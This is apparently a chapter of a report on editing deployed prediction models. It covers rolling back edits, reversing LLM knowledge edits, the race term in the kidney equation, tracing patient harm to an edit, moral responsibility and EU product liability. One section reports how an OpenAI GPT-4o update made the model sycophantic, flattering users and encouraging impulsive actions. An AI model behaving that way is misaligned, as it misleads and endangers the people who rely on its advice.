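Overlapping edits also make it harder to undo a single edit. The edit for condition X also shifted the value for a related condition, whose key is (1, 1), from (1, 1) to (1, 4). Suppose the editor noticed this and restored the value with a second edit, which adds a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (−1.5, −1.5). If the clinic later subtracts only the edit for condition X, the second edit is no longer needed but stays in the model, and the related condition's value becomes (1, −2) instead of the original, correct value of (1, 1).

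A full copy avoids this problem and the small rounding errors that subtraction can leave. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so there is little reason not to keep a copy.

Someone who has neither a copy nor the stored change can only estimate the original. Youssef and colleagues, whose work on tracing edits the previous section described, do this with a *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one layers:

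W′ = s1u1v1ᵀ + s2u2v2ᵀ + s3u3v3ᵀ + ...

Each u is a column, each v is a column turned on its side, and the numbers s1, s2 and so on give the strength of each layer, in descending order. Methods such as ROME change the matrix so strongly that the new answer tends to end up in the strongest layers. Youssef and colleagues therefore drop the first few layers and run the model with the rest. They tested this on 310 ROME edits for each model, checking whether the next token matched the one the unedited model would have produced.

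| Editing method and model | Original answer restored | Inserted answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 95% | 1% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 80% | 2% |
| ROME, Llama 3 | 80% | 6% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 63% | 26% |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 75% | 2% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 55% | 6% |
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 74% | 0% |

The method removes inserted answers more reliably than it restores the original ones. Llama 3's original answer for the singer Doug Paisley's country of origin was Canada. An edit changed the answer to Belgium, and reversing the edit changed it to the United States. A clinic that used the method to remove the inserted answer "drug B" could similarly end up with drug C instead of the original answer.

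The table also shows the best result for each model, but finding it required knowing the original answers. This requirement hardly matters for ROME, because dropping 15 layers works about as well as dropping the best number of layers on all four models. For MEND on GPT2-XL, dropping one layer restored 74 percent of the answers, but dropping three restored only 20 percent. AlphaEdit spreads its changes more thinly, so Youssef and colleagues had to drop 2,162 layers from Llama 3 to restore 64 percent.

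Dropping layers could also damage the rest of the model. On six standard language tests, the reversed versions of Llama 3 did about as well as the edited versions. Youssef and colleagues did not compare either with the unedited model on these tests, so any damage common to both would not show up. The method is useful for a downloaded model of unknown history, but a hospital should not rely on it to undo its own edits.

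### What a rollback leaves in place

Undoing an edit may leave patients in more danger than if nobody had ever edited the model. Suppose the physicians at a hospital know that the pneumonia score is too low for people with asthma, and admit these patients anyway. After an edit corrects the score, the physicians can stop overriding it, and new colleagues never hear of the problem. If the wards then fill up and the hospital rolls the edit back, the scores for patients with asthma will be too low again, but the physicians will no longer be in the habit of ignoring them.

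If an edit causes many false alarms, nurses may learn to ignore the alarm and keep ignoring it after the rollback. The hospital therefore has to announce a rollback as clearly as it announces an edit, and tell staff which patients' scores have changed and what to do about them.

Staff may have adjusted other systems to suit an edit, so undoing the edit alone can cause harm. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, an edit that makes System A rate more patients with asthma as high-risk also makes System C raise more alarms on the ward. Suppose the hospital makes System C less sensitive to stop the extra alarms. If it then rolls back only System A, these patients lose their high-risk rating while System C remains less sensitive, so its alarms may come too late. A usable snapshot therefore includes the settings of every system that receives System A's risk score, and staff should restore them together.

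Data collected while an edit was in use also remain after it is undone, and can carry its effects into the next version of the model. The sepsis model learned from whether doctors treated a child. The physician's higher scores for very low blood pressure would probably lead doctors to treat more children, including some whose readings are wrong, and each of these children would be recorded as a case that needed treatment. If the hospital rolls back the edit but later retrains the model on these records, the model may learn the high scores from them.

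The pneumonia model learned from deaths, so an edit to it could have the opposite effect. If the edit raised the scores of patients with asthma, hospitals would admit more of them and more would survive. The new records would then make asthma look even safer than before, so the edit would look wrong even though it had worked.

Storing the model's version with each record lets data scientists find the affected period, but they still have to decide what to do with the records from it. Excluding only the children the edit flagged would remove an unusual group and distort the data in another way. Excluding the whole period is cleaner but may waste a year of records.

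### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had made the update by further training, not by an edit, but its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rollback in unusual detail.

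OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Although OpenAI had the old weights ready, five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

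Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the sycophancy together. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

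A hospital could make the same mistake with an edited risk score. If nurses say the new scores feel wrong but every statistic looks fine, the statistics may be measuring the wrong thing.

OpenAI wrote that it had not paid enough attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal questions. It could restore the old model, but it could not undo the decisions of people who had acted on bad advice. It also had no simple way to repair the harm, because advice can affect people in many different ways. The kidney case is easier to study because the harm was mostly lost time, which a transplant system can measure.

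### The race term in the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In 1999 researchers adjusted an equation for estimating GFR so that Black patients got higher results than others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the researchers relied on some studies with few Black participants and on a false theory about creatinine.

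In a widely used version from 2009, the estimate for a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre is

141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^(age) × 1.159 if he is Black

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the equation is a small additive model. Removing the factor of 1.159 is therefore the same kind of edit as deleting the asthma effect. The alternative is to retrain, or *refit*, the equation without race, which also changes the other numbers.

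The choice matters most near a GFR of 20, because US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to collect waiting time for a transplant only when their GFR falls below about that level. The first two columns of figures in the table are for an invented 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6. The last two come from a test on 4,050 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly.

| Equation | Estimate if he is Black | Estimate if he is not | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others |
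|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.4 | 18.5 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Race term deleted | 18.5 | 18.5 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 19.7 | 19.7 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

If the man were Black, the equation with the race term would make him wait until his kidneys got worse before he could start collecting waiting time. Deleting the term or refitting the equation without it would let him start at once. But deleting the term replaces an error of 3.7 for Black participants with a larger one in the opposite direction, because the other numbers in the equation were fitted with it included. Refitting halves that larger error but gives everyone else an error about the size of the half that remains. The difference in error between the groups is equally large after either change.

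*A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022) describes how a task force of two American kidney organisations considered 26 approaches, narrowed them to five and judged these on six criteria, including accuracy, ease of introduction and consequences for patients. The task force recommended the refitted equation for all American laboratories because it was available immediately, its developers included a diverse group of people, and its likely consequences did not fall disproportionately on any one group. The task force also wanted doctors to measure cystatin C, another substance in the blood, more often. An equation that uses both substances and leaves out race gave estimates that were only 0.1 too low for Black participants in the same test and 2.9 too high for the others.

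An estimate of kidney function that is too low can bring an earlier diagnosis and transplant, but it can also keep a patient from a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. An estimate that is too high can delay treatment or expose someone to such a drug. On survey data from 1999 to 2002, the refitted equation raises the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3 to 16.3 percent and lowers the share among other adults from 11.7 to 10.3 percent, or about 3 million fewer diagnoses in the second group. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, projects 5.51 million fewer and argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function.

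Researchers also disagree about how inaccurate the old equation was for people with failing kidneys. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* found that without the race term, Black patients' estimated GFR in one long-running study would have fallen below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner. It also found that the equation with the race term overestimated measured GFR near that level. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* used data from the same research programme and attributed this overestimate to how the researchers chose patients. When patients are chosen for a low measured GFR, their estimates tend to be higher than the measurements, and this also happened with patients who were not Black. Among patients chosen for a low estimate instead, the old equation showed no bias, and removing the race term would have introduced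 one.

This is a good objection, and it weakens the claim that deleting the term would have made the estimates more accurate. Even so, Black patients had to reach a higher creatinine level than others before they could collect waiting time. Whether that was unfair depends partly on which errors matter most, which the task force had to weigh along with the statistics.

### Giving back waiting time

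The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned kidney-function equations with a race term from 27 July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). Transplant programmes could use any equation without one. The ban rolled back the race weight for new estimates, but OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* acknowledges that it gave people already on the list no way to regain lost time.

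A second policy, in force from 5 January 2023, gave transplant programmes a year to check every Black candidate on their lists and apply for credit for those who had qualified earlier, according to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, which ran the network. Programmes also had to notify all their candidates before and after the check. Progress was slow at first, and by 5 July only 12 of the 232 active programmes had confirmed that they were finished, according to a monitoring report by OPTN (2023).

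By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received waiting-time credit. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*, which covers a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, reports a median credit of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The credit mattered because the average wait is three to five years. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 people with credit received a kidney during the study, although many of them would presumably have received one anyway.

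*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports what happened to 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre. Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit. Some had not qualified earlier because doctors discovered their disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others probably had qualified but could not prove it, because the old blood test they needed might be in another hospital's files.

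| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| Required laboratory records missing | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Taken off the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Almost as many people therefore went without credit because of missing records as received it. The policy also could not help people who never joined a waiting list because a high estimate had delayed their referral. Credit moves people up the queue, but it does not restore the health they lost while waiting.

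A hospital that edits a model can avoid the problem of missing records at little cost by storing each patient's inputs and the scores from both the old and the edited model, along with the model's version. If the edit turns out to be harmful, the hospital can then take minutes to list the patients for whom it changed a decision, and call them in for a check-up or offer the treatment they missed. Such a late remedy works for a patient whose disease progresses slowly, or for a borrower whom a bank wrongly refused. If a child has died of sepsis, the hospital can only explain, apologize and perhaps pay compensation.

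### What to monitor

The simplest way to get this list is to reverse the silent trial by keeping the old model running in the background while the edited one is in use. Each day, the software then lists the patients for whom the two models would lead to different decisions. Other warning signs take longer to appear.

| Signal | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on which the old and edited models differ | Hours | Does not show which decision was better |
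| Overrides and complaints from staff | Days | People stop complaining if nobody responds |
| False alarms, counted for each subgroup | Weeks to months | A treated child may recover without anyone learning whether she needed the treatment |
| Missed cases and deaths | Years | Too few cases, and care affects the outcome |

The delay for missed cases follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose staff missed an average of one sepsis case a year among the children whose scores an edit lowers, and the edit doubles this to two. If cases occur independently, the probability of exactly x cases when the average is m is

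e^(−m) × m^x / x!

The hospital decides to raise the alarm if it sees so many missed cases that there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing at least that many at the old rate. After one year, this takes four cases, and the chance of seeing that many at the new rate is only 14 percent. After three years it takes seven cases, and the chance is 39 percent. After five years it takes ten cases, and only then is the chance better than even. By that time the edit has led to about five additional missed cases.

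Five similar hospitals using the same edited model could pool their counts and reach the same point in one year. A single hospital should not wait for the statistics. It can review every missed case and check whether the old model would have raised the alarm. Even one child missed by the edited model whom the old model would have caught is reason enough to look at the edit again.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and study its long-term performance there. That study would have the same problem of too few cases. At the rate in the records they loaded, a hospital that sees 10,000 children a year could expect only about 38 with blood pressure readings below −20, and most of those readings would be faulty. The study would also need a better outcome measure than whether a child received treatment, because the edited score influences treatment.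 One option would be to have independent physicians judge which children had sepsis.

### Who may order a rollback

Stopping an edit should be easier than approving one, because harm can continue until a committee meets. Any physician on duty should be able to stop using the score for her own patients. One named person on each shift, who did not make or approve the edit, should be able to order a rollback for the whole hospital. The committee can then review the order within a few days. The editor should advise on whether the edit stays but should not decide alone, because she has a reason to defend her work.

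However, undoing an edit is not always safer. If the hospital rolls back the asthma edit because of a shortage of beds, it restores a score that causes patients with asthma to be sent home. The person in charge therefore also needs to be able to switch off the score for certain patients and have physicians assess them without it. This can take effect as soon as staff are told, much as OpenAI's new instructions took effect before its rollback was complete.

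The hospital should practise a rollback at least once before it needs one. A practice run shows how long it takes, whether the old snapshot still works with the current software, and whether anyone has forgotten a connected system. Putting the edit back after a rollback should require the full approval process, including new tests, because the original tests missed whatever caused the alarm.

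## Tracing a harm to an edit and judging the editor

A hospital can undo an edit without knowing whether it harmed anyone, but the family of a harmed child will want to know. The hospital has to find out whether the edit changed what happened to the child and, if so, whether anyone acted wrongly.

### Replaying a case

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis model that alerts the doctor when a child's predicted risk is at least 15 percent. The model's temperature curve has a dip, and a physician uses GAM Changer's align tool to set all the scores in the region around it to the region's average. The scores below are invented, and each bin contains the same number of children.

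| Temperature (°F) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 101 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 101 to 102 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 102 to 103 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 103 to 104 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The edit fills the dip but lowers the scores between 101 and 103°F. Two weeks later a girl comes in with a temperature of 101.5°F. The software raises no alert, the doctor sends her home, and she dies of sepsis.

If the hospital has stored her inputs and both versions of the model, an investigator can run her case through each version. Everything except temperature adds up to −2.38. With temperature included, her total was −1.68 before the edit and −1.78 after it. The edit lowered her predicted risk from 15.7 to 14.4 percent and removed the alert. The investigator should change only the model version, leaving even a faulty blood pressure reading as it was, because the unedited model would have used that reading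 too.

The replay shows what the software would have done, but the alert was only advice to the doctor. Suppose doctors at this hospital treat 60 percent of children just above the alert threshold and 45 percent of those just below it, who get no alert. The girl was among the 55 percent left untreated without an alert. If alerts never discourage treatment, they would change the decision for 15 of every 55 such children, so an alert would have given her a 27 percent chance of treatment rather than 60 percent. If prompt treatment saves half of the children who would otherwise die, the chance that the edit caused her death is about 14 percent.

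If seven children died in these circumstances, the edit would on average have caused one of the deaths, but nobody could say which one. The estimate also assumes that children just above and just below the threshold are alike, and that this doctor responds to alerts as her colleagues do. The investigator can ask the doctor what she would have done without the edit, but she knows how the case ended and has a stake in the answer.

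A bank whose software automatically refuses every applicant below a cut-off can skip this step, because the replay shows what the decision would have been. If a credit officer makes the final decision, the bank faces the same uncertainty as the hospital.

### When several edits combine

Suppose instead that a colleague has also edited the breathing curve, and that the girl's risk would have been 16.0 percent without either edit. The table shows her risk if each edit lowers her log-odds by 0.10, and if each lowers them by 0.05.

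| Version of the model | Each edit subtracts 0.10 | Each edit subtracts 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither edit | 16.0%, alert | 16.0%, alert |
| Either edit alone | 14.7%, no alert | 15.3%, alert |
| Both edits | 13.5%, no alert | 14.7%, no alert |

An investigator might test the edits by undoing them one at a time. Undoing just one of the larger edits would not bring the alert back, so the investigator would clear both, although together they removed it. Undoing either of the smaller edits would restore the alert, so the investigator would implicate both, although neither would have removed it alone.

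The investigator has to run every combination of edits. Seven edits give 2⁷ = 128 versions, and a computer can score them all in moments if the model is additive. For a neural network, some combinations may make no sense, because an editor may have chosen later weights to fit earlier ones.

Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* separates harm that many people cause together from harm that arises because nobody anticipated a combination of factors. The smaller edits can cause the second kind, since two careful physicians could each make a change that is safe alone but harmful when combined with the other. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever released both edits without testing them together.

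### Leaving a dangerous pattern alone

Now suppose the physician notices the dip, has permission to fill it and does nothing. A boy with a temperature of 103.5°F has a predicted risk of 14.2 percent, so his doctor gets no alert, and the boy dies too.

There is no edited version to replay, so the investigator has to construct one. Raising the dip from 0.48 to 0.60 would have put the boy's risk at 15.7 percent and triggered an alert, but raising it to 0.54 would have put his risk at 14.9 percent, too low for an alert. People who know what happened to the boy will favour the edit that would have triggered the alert. It would be fairer to ask several physicians who do not know about the case to redraw the curve, and count how many of their versions would have triggered an alert.

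The physician who edited the real sepsis model feared this kind of death. But that does not mean everyone who can edit a model has a duty to do so. A doctor who sees a flaw in a model that nobody can change can only warn her colleagues. Being able to edit the model removes that excuse, but she could still be wrong about the flaw, and her edit would affect other doctors' patients.

The physician has a smaller duty, which is to report the pattern and stop relying on the score for those of her own patients whom it affects. Both take little time, so doing neither is hard to excuse. Once she has reported it, the hospital has to decide what to do, and if nobody reads her report for a year, the hospital is mainly responsible for the missing alert. A duty to edit makes sense for the people whose job is to maintain the model, when the danger is serious and a tested repair is available. If every physician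 with access had that duty, many would sensibly refuse access.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. In his view, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is responsible for what the machine does within its specification, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything else it does.

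A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own program. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

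An edited additive model does not fit Matthias's argument well, because its weights stay the same until someone changes them. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older systems whose rules people can inspect and correct, and a temperature curve is much like such a rule. The editor could see that 0.70 had become 0.60. She could not know which child would come in with a temperature of 101.5°F, but she can still be responsible for the harm, just as a speeding driver can be responsible without knowing in advance which pedestrian he will hit.

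The argument is stronger for a neural network, especially if an AI system chose the new weights and the physician cannot tell what they do. But someone still decided that the tests justified putting the edit into use.

Matthias also describes a lung cancer detection program whose programmer deliberately accepts more false alarms to miss fewer tumours. He thinks nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for the false alarms if people know the program's limitations beforehand. This seems to confuse responsibility with blame. The programmer may deserve no blame, but he chose which mistake the program would make more often, and a healthy patient who receives a cancer diagnosis can reasonably ask him why. The same goes for a physician who raises sepsis scores out of caution.

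Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses a similar distinction to argue that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and were obliged to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say the death has nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

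By this standard, the girl's parents could ask the editor for an explanation without first proving that she was careless. But the lorry driver certainly caused a death, whereas the editor probably did not. The hospital should still give the parents an explanation, with the editor's help, because doing so takes little effort and saying nothing would look like indifference.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* also denies that technology creates such a gap, while *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome one. A physician weighing missed cases against false alarms might like to leave that choice to a machine, but the machine would still favour one mistake over the other, and patients would find it harder to ask anyone why.

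### Many hands

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to either collective agency or the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this problem among government officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996.

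Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and others in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which starts from the view that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it by acting wrongly. With machine learning, the cause may lie in the choice of data, the type of model, a component from another company or the way staff use the result.

An edit is unusually easy to isolate, since a replay shows exactly how it changed the girl's score, but it is not necessarily the most important cause. If the threshold had been 14 percent instead of 15, her score would have triggered an alert even after the edit. The committee that chose the threshold therefore made as much difference to the alert as the editor did. The developers who trained the model on past treatment decisions also shaped her score, but replaying their choices would mean building another model. Investigators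 can easily blame the editor just because they can measure the edit's effect.

The replay also weakens the common excuse that any model will make some errors. Cooper and colleagues describe an imaginary skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent, whose developers can dismiss any particular mistake as one of the expected errors. Every sepsis score misses some children, and a hospital could likewise say so, but the old model would have raised an alert for this girl, so the hospital has to explain why it made the change.

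Cooper and colleagues also warn that involving affected people in building a model makes it possible to shift blame onto them. A hospital with a patient representative on its approval committee should take this warning seriously. If she was not trained to read the test results, the people who prepared them cannot convincingly defend themselves by pointing to her vote.

### A convenient person to blame

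*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to a failing automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level.

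In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's built-in safety features did not work while Uber's software was driving. Even so, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

The doctor who sent the girl home could easily end up in this position. She received no alert and may not have known that anyone had changed the score. The editor did control the part that failed, so it may be fair to blame her, but doing so can still draw blame away from the technology. The vendor can truthfully say that its original model would have raised an alert for the girl. It can add that the hospital's physicians had a tool to fill the dip before the boy came in and did not use it. Letting customers edit the model can therefore make a defect in the product look like the customer's mistake.

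Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because investigators had spent months on the case before it drew publicity. A hospital should therefore finish the replay and interview everyone involved before it announces that an editor made a mistake.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that can help judge whether naming an editor closes the responsibility gap. They wrote mainly about weapons but intended the conditions to apply more widely.

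- **Tracking:** the system responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The pneumonia model made a similar mistake when it treated asthma as a sign of safety, and a good edit corrects this.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

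The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts, so there is still a responsibility gap.

A hospital runs the same risk if it guards against mistakes by having one person propose an edit and another make it. The data scientist may know that averaging lowers some children's scores but consider that a medical matter, while the physician may accept responsibility for the edit believing that it only fills a dip. Putting her name in the record does not correct that belief. It would help much more to show her which past patients would have lost an alert, and to ask her to sign only after she has reviewed them.

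Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful human control does not guarantee good decisions. A credit officer who edits a loan model to increase his bonus may understand what he is doing and who could object. If so, there is no responsibility gap, and he deserves the blame.

### Who deserves blame for the missing alert

Philosophers disagree about the conditions for moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes. In the girl's case, we can reasonably ask what each person knew, what each could control and whether each had a reasonable alternative. Ignorance should count as an excuse only if the person could not easily have found out. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, an editor who skips a simple test is responsible for not knowing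 what it would have shown.

| Who | Knowledge | Control | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Could see the curve fall between 101 and 103°F | Chose the average setting | Raise only the dip |
| Approver | Depends on the evidence the committee received | Could refuse the edit | Ask which children would lose an alert |
| Employer | Knew how much time and training the editor had | Set her workload and the approval process | Pay for an independent test |
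| Tool maker | Knew that averaging lowers some scores, but perhaps not how the hospital would use the tool | Designed the tool but did not make the edit | Warn users when an edit lowers anyone's predicted risk |

The editor could have raised only the dip. This would have led to more false alarms than averaging did, because children between 101 and 103°F would have kept their higher scores. If she preferred false alarms to missed cases, as the physician in the real session did, she should have accepted the extra false alarms. She therefore deserves some blame if she did not look at the rest of the curve, but much less if she looked, tested the edit and had good evidence that the extra false alarms would do more harm.

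The girl's death does not make the edit more careless. If another hospital made the same edit after the same tests, and no such child happened to come in, its editor would be equally at fault. Investigators who start only after a death can easily overlook this.

Approvers are more to blame if they had a list of lost alerts and did not read it than if the editor kept it from them. The employer may deserve more blame than either if it gave the editor one hour, no test data and a committee that approves everything. The editor may still be partly to blame, because she could have refused to release an untested edit. But refusing is harder for a junior doctor than for a department head, and anyone assigning blame should take that into account.

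The tool maker's share of the blame depends on how easy it made these checks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check in advance whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that its designers must not make this check unduly difficult. GAM Changer largely meets this duty by displaying both curves and requiring a review, but a tool that showed only the change in overall accuracy would not. Cooper and colleagues add that the maker of a general-purpose model may share the blame if it does not make the intended use clear, and the same reasoning applies to a general-purpose editing tool.

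### Following a guideline or one's own judgement

Suppose two physicians make the same averaging edit at different hospitals. One follows a pediatric society's guideline, which recommends averaging across any plateau with an unexplained dip. The other relies on her own judgement. Each edit removes an alert for a child who then dies.

The physician who followed the guideline has the better excuse. She had reason to believe that many experts had considered the risks, and some of the blame passes to those who wrote it. But she still had to check whether it suited her hospital's patients. If her own tests showed that sick children would no longer trigger alerts, the guideline would be a poor excuse for ignoring the results.

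The physician who relied on her own judgement has more to explain, but she is not necessarily more at fault. She may have tested the edit carefully and asked colleagues to challenge it. Sometimes she has to rely on her own judgement because experts have not agreed on a guideline. Wang and colleagues called for editing guidelines in 2022 but noted that the right edit depends on the data, the model and its use. An editor without a guideline should say when her edit rests on a value judgement, so that the approvers can decide whether the institution shares it.

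Cooper and colleagues describe professional standards as a baseline for judging conduct, but warn that standards do not guarantee accountability. For example, laboratories and doctors who used the race term in the kidney equation were following common practice, so few of them individually deserve much blame, but thousands of Black patients lost time on the transplant waiting list. A guideline can spread one mistake to every hospital that follows it. Those who write it should therefore state their evidence, name someone to receive reports of harm, and revise the guideline when those reports show a problem.

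## Settling who is legally liable

The parents of the girl who lost her alert may want to know who has to pay compensation as well as who is to blame. The answers can differ, because a company can owe compensation without having been careless, and a careless editor may never pay anything herself. In the European Union, much will soon depend on whether the developer agreed to the edit, while in the US it matters more who was careless.

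### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they took every care. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, because products launched on that day would have fallen under neither this directive nor the old one.

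Software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. The introductory notes to the European Union's directive name AI systems as an example and treat their developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A university group that gives away a sepsis model would therefore not be liable under the directive, but a company that built the model into its own product would be liable for the model's faults.

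A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. A sepsis alert is also meant to prevent harm, although people can hardly expect it to catch every case. A later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This should reassure a hospital worried that filling a dip in a model's curve would amount to admitting the old curve was dangerous.

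The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone refused a loan because of an edit would have to rely on other laws.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. If a hospital bought a model in 2024 and makes a large edit in 2027, the new rules may apply to the edited version.

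### Whether a hospital becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Product safety law, including the AI Act, decides what counts as substantial. If it sets no threshold for a product, a modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
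- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

The averaging edit that removed the girl's alert could well meet both conditions, because it made missed cases more likely among children with temperatures between 101 and 103°F. An edit that only raised the dip would be harder to classify, because it would reduce missed cases but might lead to more unnecessary antibiotics, which can also do harm.

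It is less clear whether the rule covers a hospital that edits a vendor's model only for its own use. The hospital doesn't supply the model to anyone. The directive defines putting a product into service as its first use when nobody has placed it on the market before. The vendor had already sold this model, so the rule, read literally, does not cover the hospital.

Under the introductory notes, however, a substantially modified product counts as a new product. If the change is made through software, the new product goes into service when the change is made. On this reading, nobody has sold the edited model before, and the hospital is its first user. Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. It would be odd if a hospital were liable for a model it built itself but not for a vendor's model it had rewritten. The reading that makes the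 hospital liable therefore seems stronger, but courts have yet to decide.

Public hospitals seem to have only a weak argument that they do not act commercially, because the notes extend the rules to products made for publicly funded services.

In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) argues that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer by merely using the model. The same should hold for a hospital that uses a vendor's score unchanged.

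A hospital that does count as the manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its edit did not affect. This is easiest with an additive model. Suppose the vendor's blood pressure curve caused the model to miss a child's sepsis, and the hospital had edited only the temperature curve. If the child's temperature fell outside the edited bins, the hospital could show that the edit did not change her score. In a neural network, the changed weights may influence every score, so it is hard to identify a part the edit did not affect.

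### When the original developer stays liable

A developer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and this was within its control. A modification is within the developer's control if the developer makes, authorises or consents to it.

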